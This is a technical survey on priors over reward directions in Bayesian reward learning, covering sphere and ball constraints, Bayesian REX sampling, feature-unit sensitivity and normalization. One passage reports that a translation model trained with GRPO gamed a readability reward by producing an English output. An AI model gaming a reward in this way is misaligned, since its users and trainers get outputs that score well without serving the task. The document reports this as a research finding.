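| Number of features k | 5th percentile of r | Median of r | P(r ≤ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With 4 features, a uniform prior on the ball gives some probability to shorter weight vectors, which describe noisier people. With 64 features, nearly all of the ball's volume lies just under the surface, so the prior is almost the same as a uniform prior on the sphere. With that many features, the ball is a poor way to express doubt about the noise level. The length r has density kr^(k−1) for k features, so when k = 64 the likelihood at r = 0.5 would have to be 2⁶³ times the likelihood at r = 1 to make the two lengths equally probable.

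To speed up sampling, both papers also replace the softmax likelihood of an answer with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), where ψ is the difference in features between the two trajectories and I is 1 or −1 depending on the answer. This equals 1 for a w of any length that agrees with the answer, and rises towards 1 as a w that disagrees gets shorter. Consistent answers are evidence for a longer w under the softmax, but no answer is under the approximation, and the zero vector always attains the maximum likelihood. Only the ball's larger volume near its surface keeps the samples away from the origin. This matters little for the measure that Bıyık and Sadigh report, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the average sample, because the cosine does not depend on length. It would matter for any use of the samples that depends on how large the reward is.

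### Three posteriors over direction

Some researchers use no norm limit and give w a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every weight. Dividing each posterior draw by its L2 norm then produces a sample of directions. Together with the L2 sphere and the L2 ball, this makes three ways to arrive at a posterior over u. Before any data arrive, all of them give every direction the same density. Afterwards the densities are

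Sphere: p(u | data) ∝ L(βu)

Ball: p(u | data) ∝ ∫₀¹ L(βru) r^(k−1) dr

Gaussian: p(u | data) ∝ ∫₀^∞ L(βru) r^(k−1) exp(−r²/(2σ²)) dr

The factor r^(k−1) appears because a thin shell of radius r has volume proportional to r^(k−1). Each formula averages the likelihood over a different distribution of lengths, and on the sphere this distribution puts all its mass at r = 1. The three posteriors therefore correspond to different beliefs about how noisy the choices are.

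The difference can be large. Suppose an annotator answers ten comparisons between trajectories with two features. The preferred trajectory's features minus the rejected one's are (0.2, 1) in nine comparisons and (0.2, −3) in the tenth. The direction (1, 0) fits all ten answers by a small margin, while (0, 1) fits nine by a larger margin and gets the tenth wrong by a still larger one.

| Prior | β | Posterior density at (1, 0) divided by density at (0, 1) |
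|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 5 | about 150,000 |
| Ball | 5 | about 50 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 5 | about 700 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sphere | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On the sphere with β = 5, the tenth answer nearly rules out (0, 1), under which its likelihood is about e⁻¹⁵. In the ball, (0, 1) can have a length of around 0.2, which makes one serious mistake in ten answers unsurprising. The Gaussian also allows lengths above 1, which raise the likelihood of the answers that (1, 0) weakly agrees with, so its ratio is higher than the ball's. On the sphere with β = 1 or less, (0, 1) becomes the more probable direction.

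For the Gaussian prior, only the product σβ matters, as substituting r = σt into the integral shows. A vector of k independent Gaussian weights has a typical length of σ√k. With 64 features and σ = 1, this is about 8, so choices are roughly eight times as decisive, in log-odds, as under a unit-sphere prior with the same β. Setting σ = 1/√k makes the typical length 1. With 64 features, the lengths then vary by only about 9%, so the Gaussian, ball and sphere priors imply nearly the same level of noise.

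A researcher who is unsure about the noise can keep w on the sphere and give β a separate prior. *The Missing Coefficients* does this on its simplex of non-negative weights. It shows that each pair of a weight vector and a temperature corresponds to exactly one nonzero vector of unconstrained weights, which is the weight vector divided by the temperature. A prior on β is thus a prior on the length of the unconstrained vector, and the researcher chooses it directly, without the factor r^(k−1). The data can separate w from β only if the feature differences between the compared responses span all k dimensions.

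Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use no norm limit. Their reward is a neural network with parameters θ = Az + θ*, where θ* comes from a short training run, A is a fixed matrix and z is a short vector. The prior on z is a zero-mean Gaussian with equal variances. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance of z, approximating the Bradley-Terry model by a linear one with Gaussian noise. The belief stays Gaussian, so drawing many rewards from it takes little compute. Normalizing the sampled values of z would not produce a posterior over reward directions, because doubling z does not double the reward. To put the sampled rewards on a common scale, an analyst would have to normalize the rewards or returns themselves.

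### Uniform on the L1 sphere and uniform on the L2 sphere

Uniform priors on the L1 and L2 spheres also give different distributions over reward directions. With two features, the L2 sphere is a circle, and a uniform draw from it makes every angle equally probable. The L1 sphere is a diamond, and a uniform draw is equally likely to land anywhere along its edges. A short piece of edge near a corner covers a smaller angle from the origin than an equally short piece near the middle of an edge, which is closer to the origin. A reward on one feature alone is therefore twice as probable, per degree, as one that weights both features equally.

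For k features, let u be a direction with L2 length 1. The L1 sphere is 1/‖u‖₁ from the origin in that direction, so a narrow cone around u contains a share of the L1 ball proportional to 1/‖u‖₁^k. The uniform L1 prior therefore weights u by this factor relative to the uniform L2 prior. Since ‖u‖₁ is 1 for a single feature and √k for an even spread, the L1 prior favours rewards that a few features dominate. With 64 features, the largest absolute weight is on average 4.7 times the mean absolute weight under the uniform L1 prior, and a little over three times under the uniform L2 prior.

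These priors also make predictions about policies before anyone has seen a demonstration. Let Δμ be the difference between two policies' feature expectations, so that their return gap is w·Δμ. Under a uniform prior on the L2 sphere, flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution unchanged, so each weight has mean zero and the weights are uncorrelated. Their squares sum to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected square of 1/k. It follows that

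Var(w·Δμ) = Σ E[w_i²] Δμ_i² = ‖Δμ‖₂²/k,

and the standard deviation of the gap is ‖Δμ‖₂/√k. For 64 features this is an eighth of the largest gap the sphere permits, which is the dual norm ‖Δμ‖₂. Before seeing any data, the analyst has already put a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 on a gap of more than half the worst case.

On the L1 sphere, each weight has an expected square of 2/(k(k+1)), which gives a standard deviation of ‖Δμ‖₂ · √(2/(k(k+1))). With k = 64 features, the standard deviation is 0.022‖Δμ‖₂, compared with 0.125‖Δμ‖₂ on the L2 sphere.

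For policies A and B, Δμ = (1, −1.2), and the prior standard deviation of the gap in value is 1.10 under L2 and 0.90 under L1. If the analyst adds 62 features on which A and B don't differ, the standard deviation under L2 falls to 0.20, because the fixed total length is now shared among 64 weights. Adding many irrelevant features therefore makes the two policies look more alike in value.

### Drawing from the L1 sphere and walking on it

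Using a uniform prior requires a way to draw from it, for example to generate true rewards for experiments, and a way to move around the sphere when sampling from the posterior. Brown and Niekum give algorithms for both on the L1 sphere.

To draw uniformly from the L1 sphere, they take k independent values from the Laplace distribution, which has density exp(−|x|)/2, and divide the resulting vector by its L1 norm. Each value can be computed from a uniform random number z between 0 and 1, as ln(2z) if z is below 1/2 and −ln(2 − 2z) otherwise. The method works because the joint density of the k values is proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁), which is constant on every L1 sphere, and dividing by the norm preserves this uniformity. Adding an independent exponential random number with mean 1 to the norm before dividing gives a uniform draw from the whole L1 ball, and the probability that the draw's L1 norm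 is at most x is then x^k. Dividing a vector of k independent standard Gaussian values by its L2 norm gives a uniform draw from the L2 sphere.

To sample from the posterior, Brown and Niekum use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a chain of weight vectors. At each step the algorithm proposes a new vector v near the current vector w. It accepts v with probability min(1, p(v)/p(w)), where p is the posterior density, and otherwise repeats w. In the long run the chain visits vectors in proportion to their posterior density, provided the proposal is symmetric, meaning that the algorithm is as likely to propose v from w as w from v.

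Their proposal goes through the features in pairs. For each pair, it picks clockwise or counterclockwise at random and moves the two weights a distance of 0.01 in that direction around the diamond |w_i| + |w_j| = constant. Away from the corners, this lowers the absolute value of one weight by 0.01 and raises that of the other by the same amount. At a corner, one weight reaches zero and changes sign, and the movement continues along the next edge. The L1 norm stays exactly 1, so no rescaling is needed.

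A clockwise move of 0.01 undoes a counterclockwise one, and both are equally likely, so the step for a single pair of weights is symmetric. The complete proposal is also symmetric if no weight changes sign, because the steps for different pairs can then be undone in any order. If a weight crosses zero, the order can matter and the symmetry is only approximate. In their grid worlds, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 samples and kept every 20th after that. They also removed duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations, since a pair repeated many times could dominate the likelihood.

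### Bayesian REX

Each proposal in that chain requires solving the Markov decision process again, because the softmax likelihood needs the optimal Q-values for the new weights. This is feasible in a grid world but not in an Atari game, where computing a single likelihood can take hours. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem with Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which learns from preferences between demonstrations.

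1. Collect demonstrations and preferences between them. For each Atari game they used 12 suboptimal demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, and ranked them by the true score.
2. Train a neural network on the demonstrations. From game images it learns to predict the preferences, the action between two frames, the features of the next frame and the time between two frames, and to reconstruct the image.
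3. Freeze every layer except the last. The 64 numbers that enter the last layer are the features φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s).
4. Add up the features along each demonstration τ to get its total Φ_τ, and store it.
5. Sample w from the posterior with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, in which the return of τ is w·Φ_τ.

After step 4, the sampler no longer uses the game or the network. Evaluating a proposal takes 12 products of 64-dimensional vectors and some arithmetic. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes, while a single sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor. The same linearity reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy. Multiplying a matrix whose rows are the sampled weight vectors by the policy's feature expectations gives its return under every sampled reward. The researchers use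 these returns to obtain their performance bounds for Atari.

Because Bayesian REX does not solve the decision process, preferences have to supply the information that solving it would provide. On random 6-by-6 grid worlds with four features, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX ranked random trajectories and the standard Bayesian method the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two demonstrations, the average policy loss was 1.779 for Bayesian REX and 0.044 for the standard method. With ten, it was about 0.02 for both. When both methods received only the ranked random trajectories, the standard method's loss stayed near 3, because that method treats every demonstration as an attempt to act well.

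The sampler in step 5 moves on the L2 sphere. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation η to every weight and divides the result by its L2 norm. In most games η was 0.005, so with 64 features each proposal turns the vector by about 2.3 degrees. The chain started from a random point and ran for 200,000 steps. The researchers discarded the first 5,000 steps and kept every 20th after that.

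To see that this proposal is symmetric, note that the division sends every point on the ray through v to v itself. The density of proposing v from w is therefore a sum over all the points sv on that ray, with s > 0:

q(v | w) ∝ ∫₀^∞ s^(k−1) exp(−‖sv − w‖₂²/(2η²)) ds

Expanding the squared distance gives

‖sv − w‖₂² = s²‖v‖₂² − 2s v·w + ‖w‖₂² = s² − 2s v·w + 1,

where the last step uses the fact that v and w both have L2 norm 1. What remains depends only on v·w, and swapping v and w changes nothing. Comparing posterior densities is then enough to decide whether to accept, with no correction for the proposal.

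If the sampler divided by the L1 norm, the last step would fail, because vectors on the L1 sphere have different L2 norms. With 65 features, the vector (1, 0, …, 0) has L2 norm 1 and (1/65, …, 1/65) has L2 norm 0.12. Noise with η = 0.005 turns the first by about 2.3 degrees and the second by about 18 degrees. The chain therefore takes larger steps from vectors with evenly spread weights than from sparse ones, so a move and its reverse are not equally likely.

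*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop paper on the method, used this combination of Gaussian noise, division by the L1 norm, 65 features and a stated uniform prior, with no correction in the acceptance rule. With small steps and a flat likelihood, the chain spends time in each region in inverse proportion to the square of its step size there. The size of a turn is proportional to ‖u‖₁, so the chain weights direction u by 1/‖u‖₁² relative to the uniform L2 prior. A uniform L1 prior requires a weight of 1/‖u‖₁^k, which is the same when there are two features. With 65 features, the chain behaves almost as if the prior on directions were uniform on the L2 sphere, although every sample it returns has L1 norm 1. The usual remedy is to multiply the acceptance ratio by q(w | v)/q(v | w), but this is unnecessary with the L2 norm, which the 2020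 paper uses.

### The nonnegative-return prior

The prior in Bayesian REX gives zero probability to every weight vector on the unit sphere for which the lowest-ranked demonstration, τ₁, has a negative return (w·Φ_τ₁ < 0). Brown and colleagues exclude these vectors because they want rewards that a reinforcement learning algorithm can optimize well. Their printed formula tests whether exp(βw·Φ_τ₁) is below 0, which never happens, but the accompanying text makes the intended condition clear.

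They argue that the condition is harmless because the ranking likelihood is "invariant to affine transformations of the rewards", so that the prior merely shifts the range of the learned returns. This is easy to check. Replace R(s) by aR(s) + b, with a > 0. A trajectory of T steps with return R(τ) now has return aR(τ) + bT, and the log-odds of preferring τ_j to τ_i become

β[a(R(τ_j) − R(τ_i)) + b(T_j − T_i)].

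Scaling the reward changes the likelihood. With β = 1 and a return gap of 1, doubling the reward raises the probability of preferring the trajectory with the higher return from 0.73 to 0.88. Adding a constant to the reward at each step also changes the likelihood unless the trajectories are equally long, and in Atari they usually aren't. For example, two of the Beam Rider test policies produce trajectories that average 1,373 and 2,965 steps. Adding 0.01 to the reward per step would shift the log-odds between trajectories of these lengths by about 16. The likelihood is invariant only when the same constant is added to the return of every trajectory, whatever its length.

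Rescaling the reward is also detectable for softmax demonstrators with a fixed β. Skalse and colleagues find that the only undetectable changes are adding terms of the form γF(s′) − F(s) and redistributing reward among possible next states without altering its expected value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that a suitable normalization can make the reward unique.

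Even if the invariance held, the prior could not shift anything, because a weight vector of fixed length has no free constant to adjust. The boundary w·Φ_τ₁ = 0 is a plane through the origin, so the condition discards half of the sphere. As the researchers say, the likelihood ratio between two remaining vectors stays the same, but the discarded half may contain vectors that fit the preferences better. Suppose the worse of two demonstrations has feature totals (1, −2) and the better one has (1, −1). The direction (0, 1) ranks them correctly, but the prior excludes it because it gives the worse demonstration a return of −2. The prior keeps the direction (1, 0), which rates the two demonstrations as equal.

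The surviving half also favors long episodes. If the worst demonstration has a nonnegative return, its average reward per step is at least zero, and where the reward is positive at most steps, an agent gains by staying alive. Brown and colleagues report that most rewards learned for Atari encourage longer play, including play that scores no points. They attribute this to the correlation between score and episode length in the demonstrations, but the prior also favors longer play.

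## What happens when features are rescaled

A uniform prior on the unit sphere depends on the units of the features. Suppose a driving reward includes the distance to the nearest car. If an engineer records that distance in centimeters instead of meters, its values become 100 times larger, and the weight that expresses the same preference becomes 100 times smaller. The vectors of length 1 in the new units therefore describe a different set of rewards.

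### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Let the new features be φ′ = Aφ, where A is an invertible k-by-k matrix. A diagonal A changes the unit of each feature separately, and any other A also mixes the features. With new weights w′, the reward is

w′·φ′ = w′·(Aφ) = (Aᵀw′)·φ,

so w′ describes the same reward as the old weights w = Aᵀw′. Solving for w′ and requiring it to have L2 norm 1 gives

1 = ‖w′‖₂² = wᵀA⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀΛ⁻¹w, with Λ = AᵀA.

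In terms of the old weights, the constraint set is an ellipsoid. If A is diagonal with entries a₁, …, a_k, the ellipsoid extends a distance |a_i| along axis i, so multiplying a feature by 10 raises its maximum old weight from 1 to 10.

Two kinds of change do not affect the directions. If A is a rotation, Λ is the identity matrix and the L2 sphere is unchanged, although an L1 sphere would not be. If A multiplies every feature by the same number c, the sphere only changes size, and adjusting β can compensate. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this to simplify its assumptions by dividing features whose largest L2 norm is R by R and multiplying the inverse temperature by R.

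### The angular central Gaussian prior

Suppose a researcher puts a uniform prior on the L2 sphere in the new units. Dividing a vector z of k independent standard Gaussian values by its L2 norm gives a uniform w′. Since Aᵀw′ points the same way as Aᵀz, the old direction v = w/‖w‖₂ is distributed like the direction of Aᵀz, a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance AᵀA = Λ.

Its density comes from adding up the Gaussian density along the ray rv, again with the thin-shell factor r^(k−1):

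p(v) ∝ ∫₀^∞ r^(k−1) exp(−r² vᵀΛ⁻¹v/2) dr ∝ (vᵀΛ⁻¹v)^(−k/2)

The last step substitutes t = r(vᵀΛ⁻¹v)^(1/2), which leaves an integral that no longer involves v. The resulting distribution is called the angular central Gaussian distribution. *Exact Bayesian Inference for the Bingham Distribution* (Fallaize and Kypraios, 2014) gives its full density, with normalizing constant Γ(k/2)/(2π^(k/2)|Λ|^(1/2)). *Fisher-Bingham-like normalizing flows on the sphere* (2025) constructs the distribution by applying a linear map to uniformly distributed points on the sphere and projecting them back onto it, and notes that multiplying Λ by a constant does not change the distribution.

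The ellipsoid's surface lies at distance r(v) = (vᵀΛ⁻¹v)^(−1/2) from the origin in direction v. The density is therefore proportional to r(v)^k, so directions in which the ellipsoid extends further are more probable. A Gaussian prior with a different standard deviation for each weight gives the same family of distributions. Multiplying a feature by 10 thus has the same effect on the prior over directions as keeping its units and multiplying its weight's standard deviation by 10.

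### Multiplying one of two features by 10

With two features and a uniform prior on the unit circle, each weight has probability 1/2 of being the larger in absolute value. If we multiply the first feature by 10 and put the same uniform prior on the new weights (cos θ, sin θ), the equivalent weights on the original features are (10 cos θ, sin θ). The first is then larger in absolute value whenever |tan θ| < 10, which has probability (2/π)·arctan 10, or about 0.94.

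| First feature multiplied by | Example | Probability that it has the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change | 0.50 |
| 3.6 | meters per second to kilometers per hour | 0.83 |
| 10 | centimeters to millimeters | 0.94 |
| 100 | meters to centimeters | 0.99 |

With more than two features, the same formula applies to any pair, because the ratio of two weights doesn't depend on the others. With 64 features, multiplying one by 10 raises the probability that it has the largest weight from 1/64 to about 0.79. The L1 sphere has the same problem. If there are two features and one is multiplied by 10, it has the larger weight with probability 10/11, or about 0.91.

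The change also affects the likelihood. A reward in direction v now has length r(v) in the old units, so the posterior over directions is

p(v | data) ∝ r(v)^k · L(βr(v)v).

In the earlier example, an annotator answered ten comparisons, where the preferred trajectory's features minus the rejected one's were (0.2, 1) nine times and (0.2, −3) once. With β = 1 on the original sphere, the posterior density at (1, 0) was 0.9 times the density at (0, 1). Multiplying the first feature by 10 raises this ratio to about 9,900, with the answers and β unchanged. The prior contributes a factor of 100 to the increase, and the likelihood contributes a factor of 111. The likelihood changes because a reward on the first feature alone is now ten times as large, so it gives much higher probability to the annotator's ten choices, which it only slightly favored before.

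Enough data will outweigh the prior's factor of 100. The effect on the likelihood is more persistent, because β is fixed and each direction now has its own noise level. If no point on the ellipsoid has both the right direction and the right noise level, the posterior will generally concentrate on a somewhat wrong direction, however many answers the annotator gives. Estimating β along with the weights avoids this.

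Poorly chosen units do much less damage when the answers contain no errors and the learner chooses the questions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes such a method. It starts with a box of possible weights, each between 0 and 1. The learner generates pairs of outcomes to compare, and each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it. The number of questions grows as n·log(nR/ε) for n outcome variables, a box of radius R and an error tolerance ε. If a change of units makes one weight ten times smaller, finding it to the same relative accuracy requires a tolerance ten times smaller, which adds only a number of questions proportional to n.

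### Neu and Szepesvári's counterexample

Algorithms that match feature expectations have no prior, but they measure mismatch by L2 distance, which also depends on the features' units. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the algorithm's feature scale matches the true scale, and that this assumption is hidden in the formalism.

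Their counterexample has two features, and the true reward gives each the weight 1/√2 once the features are in their true units. The algorithm doesn't know these units. To convert, its features must be multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂. In the algorithm's units, the expert's feature expectations are (0, m) with m > 0, and the apprentice's are (−ε, m), so the L2 distance between them is ε. (The paper prints 0 for the apprentice's second entry, but its algebra requires m.) The apprentice's true value divided by the expert's is

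(λ₂m − λ₁ε)/(λ₂m) = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/m).

With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 if λ₁ = λ₂, 0 if λ₁ is ten times λ₂, and −9 if λ₁ is a hundred times λ₂. The ratio falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows, while the distance the algorithm measures stays at 0.1.

This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the norm of the true weights in the algorithm's own units. Here those weights are (λ₁, λ₂)/√2, whose norm exceeds any fixed limit as λ₁ grows. If an analyst scaled the reward down until the weights had norm 1 again, the loss would be at most ε, as the theorem guarantees. But with λ₁ = 100λ₂, the expert's value would be only about 0.01, so a loss of 0.1 would be about ten times as large. The ratio of loss to expert value is also an imperfect measure, since adding a constant to the reward changes it. Still, a single tolerance for all features is sensible only if their units roughly reflect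 how much each one matters, which is part of what the algorithm is supposed to learn.

### Fitting the policy instead of the feature totals

Neu and Szepesvári's alternative is to find weights whose softmax policy reproduces the expert's action choices. The loss is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. It depends only on the policy, so changing the features' units doesn't change which policy minimizes it.

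Units can still affect the search for that minimum. An ordinary gradient step in the new units is equivalent to a step along Λ times the gradient in the old units. If one feature is multiplied by 10, its weight moves 100 times as far in the old units, and a step size that suits this weight may be far too small for the others. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step's length by how much the policy changes.

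1. For the current weights, compute the optimal Q-values and the softmax policy.
2. For each feature, compute its expected discounted total after each state and action, assuming greedy behavior from then on. Except at isolated ties between actions, this total is the derivative of the Q-value with respect to the feature's weight.
3. Use these derivatives to find the matrix H, which records how each action probability changes with each weight, and the gradient g of the loss.
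4. Move the weights against (HᵀH)⁺g, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when some weight changes have no effect on the policy.

If the steps are small enough, the sequence of policies is the same in any units.

Neu and Szepesvári's main experiments use 10-by-10 grid worlds in which each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The reward has five randomly constructed features with true weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the data are ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps each. They compare the natural gradient with the plain gradient, with RPROP (a standard method that adapts the step size of each weight) and with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. In one test they multiply the features by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. In another they add random noise of up to half each feature's maximum, in either direction,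 so the true reward may no longer be a weighted sum of the features.

| Mean error in the policy | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed with noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The plain gradient is the most accurate method on the original features, but the transformation makes its error 23 times larger. Neu and Szepesvári report that it still reaches good solutions eventually, which the theory predicts because the transformation changes only the path it takes. The test was demanding because a matrix of positive random numbers stretches the sphere towards weight vectors whose entries all have the same sign.

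The evidence against the max-margin algorithm is weaker. The algorithm's error rises by about half, but its standard deviation on the original features was 0.1476, three times the mean. The error measure also disadvantages the algorithm by penalizing policies that match the expert's value with different actions, but Neu and Szepesvári helped it by reporting the best policy from its first 100 iterations. In a second task, sailing a boat across a small lake in changing winds, the natural gradient again came closer to the expert's choices.

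The method returns a single weight vector, so a researcher who wants a posterior over rewards still needs a prior, and the features' units still matter when choosing it.

### Features between 0 and 1

One reply is that Abbeel and Ng fix the scale by requiring every feature to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing each distance by the largest possible distance gives the same feature whether the distances were measured in meters or centimeters. The requirement also rules out the negative total in the counterexample, but the counterexample still works if the first feature records collisions and has a negative true weight. If the expert never collides and the apprentice has a collision total of ε, the ratio is again 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/m).

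Scaling features to a common range gives them the same maximum, but some features reach it much more often than others. In the driving-simulator demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng recorded, a driver who was trying to hit as many cars as possible was in collision for 11.7% of the time steps, and the most careful driver for none. The share of time in the middle lane ranged from 0.3% to 100%. Both features are either 0 or 1 at each step, but the range across demonstrators is 8.5 times as wide for middle-lane use as for collisions. A uniform prior on the L2 sphere therefore gives a probability of (2/π)·arctan 8.5, or about 0.93, that the difference in lane use affects a policy's value more than the difference in collisions does, although few drivers would agree that it matters more.

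Feature matching has the same weakness. When the algorithm imitated the careful driver, its policy spent 4.2 percentage points less time in the left lane than the demonstrator and was in collision for 0.01% of the steps. A policy that matched the demonstrator's time in every lane exactly but was in collision for 4.2% of the steps would have about the same L2 distance from the demonstrator.

Rare features often have large weights because they describe events that a competent agent avoids. In Neu and Szepesvári's sailing task, five of the six true weights are between −1 and −4. The sixth, for a feature labeled "into", is −100,000, which effectively forbids heading into the wind. A uniform prior on the L2 sphere gives a probability of about 1 in 39,000 that a given weight is at least 25,000 times another in magnitude. Expert demonstrations would correct this prior only slowly, since an expert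 who always avoids the event provides no evidence on whether its weight is −100 or −100,000.

### What each normalization holds fixed

Dividing by the range is one of several ways to put features on a common scale. Each makes a different quantity equal across features or rewards. Suppose that reference trajectories are 1,000 steps long and that a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in collision at each step, independently of the other steps. Half of the drivers stay in the middle lane throughout, and the other half never enter it. The last column of the table gives the number of steps in the lane that matter as much as one step in collision when the two normalized features have equal weights.

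| Normalization | What it holds fixed | Lane steps per collision step |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the range | each feature's largest change in one step | 1 |
| Standardizing | each feature's standard deviation across steps | 50 |
| Whitening the feature totals | the standard deviation of return across trajectories, for every reward on the sphere | about 1,600 |
| Rescaling each sampled reward | the standard deviation of its return, but not the prior over directions | as in the original units |

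**Standardizing** divides each feature by its standard deviation, which is 0.01 for the collision feature and 0.5 for the lane feature. This makes rare events count more, but the result depends on the reference data. If the data came only from the careful driver, the standard deviation of the collision feature would be zero. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant would then determine how much a collision counts.

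**Whitening** also removes correlations. Let C be the covariance matrix of the feature totals Φ_τ across the reference trajectories, and let φ′ = C^(−1/2)φ. Then Λ = C⁻¹, and the sphere in the new units is the ellipsoid wᵀCw = 1 in the old ones. Since wᵀCw is the variance of the return w·Φ_τ, every reward on this ellipsoid gives returns with variance 1 across the reference trajectories. Changing the units beforehand by an invertible matrix A turns C into ACAᵀ and w into (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which leaves wᵀCw unchanged. The set of rewards and the prior over them are therefore the same in any units, even if A mixes the features. However, estimating C takes many trajectories. The 12 demonstrations in Bayesian REX span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions around their mean, so a C estimated from them would have no inverse.

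Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, studies a related prior for agents that must act on a new reward without further training. He starts from "white noise", a prior under which each state's reward is random and independent of the others. He proves that projecting such a reward onto the features gives Gaussian weights with covariance (Cov φ)⁻¹, where Cov φ is the average of φφᵀ over the states in a dataset. The directions of the weights therefore follow an angular central Gaussian distribution with Λ = (Cov φ)⁻¹. This is whitening again, with states in place of trajectories. The white-noise prior justifies whitening without reference to the features' units, but it still depends on the dataset. The variance of a state's reward is inversely proportional to how often the state appears in the dataset, so rare states tend to have large rewards.

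**Rescaling each sampled reward** means dividing w by the standard deviation of its return, √(wᵀCw). The rewards then lie on the same ellipsoid as under whitening, but each keeps its original direction. This makes the sizes of returns and losses comparable across rewards, but it does not correct a prior that favored one feature because of its units.

Recent work applies these normalizations mostly to training with several known rewards, where adding the rewards with equal coefficients raises the same problem. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, adds up each output's rewards, and standardizes the sums within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the training signal then mostly follows the reward with the largest variance. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the signal's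 correlations with the rewards are 0.20 and 0.98. Their variant standardizes each reward before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71 regardless of the rewards' units.

This was tested on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was in English, and it scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A separate language model preferred the GRPO translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time. With the variant, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and the preference rate was 69%.

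Designers do not always want equal influence. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the reward terms by one common number, because standardizing each term separately would erase their relative scale. Robotics engineers often set that scale deliberately, whereas in the translation task the scales were accidents of how other people had built the scoring models. Features in reward inference usually resemble the translation scores, since the weights are unknown and the designer has seldom chosen the units to express importance.

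Researchers also disagree about which samples to use when computing the scale of each reward. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on molecule design, standardizes each reward within the group of samples for one prompt, so the trade-off between rewards varies from prompt to prompt. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes the means and standard deviations once on a reference set and freezes them, because they would otherwise shift as the policy improves. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the range among trajectories generated for similar preferences, so a small gain on an objective has a large effect if those trajectories hardly differ on it.

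### Features learned by a neural network

A hand-written feature has a unit that someone can look up, but the unit of a feature inside a neural network is arbitrary, because the next layer's weights can compensate for any change in it. If one feature becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the network's output stays the same. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) states more generally that when a layer computes AZ + b from features Z, replacing Z by QZ and A by AQ⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that a large family of models determines its features up to a linear transformation, and finds that trained networks come closer to this as models and datasets grow.

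Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore lead to different priors over rewards, related by the matrix Λ = QᵀQ. If Q is a rotation, a prior on the L2 sphere is unaffected, but a prior on the L1 sphere changes. The L1 prior also favors rewards that a few features dominate. This preference is hard to justify here because, as *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* shows, almost every invertible linear transformation turns a function of a few features into one that depends on all of them.

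In practice, three parts of the training objective that Brown and colleagues used for Bayesian REX do influence the scale.

- The image-reconstruction task includes a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian distribution, which discourages features much larger than 1.
- The squared error in predicting the next frame's features is measured in the features' own units, so shrinking all the features reduces it.
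- Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, makes it costly to use very small features, because the later layers would need large weights to compensate.

The researchers chose the relative task weights empirically to balance the sizes of the task losses. The features' scales are a by-product of that balance, and there is no reason to expect a feature's scale to match its importance to the player. The unit L2 norm on the reward weights nevertheless treats all 64 features as equally important per unit.

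The scale of the features can also change while a network is training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in reward models for language models in *When Distance Distracts*. These models usually apply one linear layer to the network's final features and learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley-Terry model. The average distance between the features of the two responses shifted substantially during training. The update to the linear layer is proportional to that distance, so the model learns little from a pair with similar features, such as two responses that differ by a single coding error, even when it ranks them wrongly.

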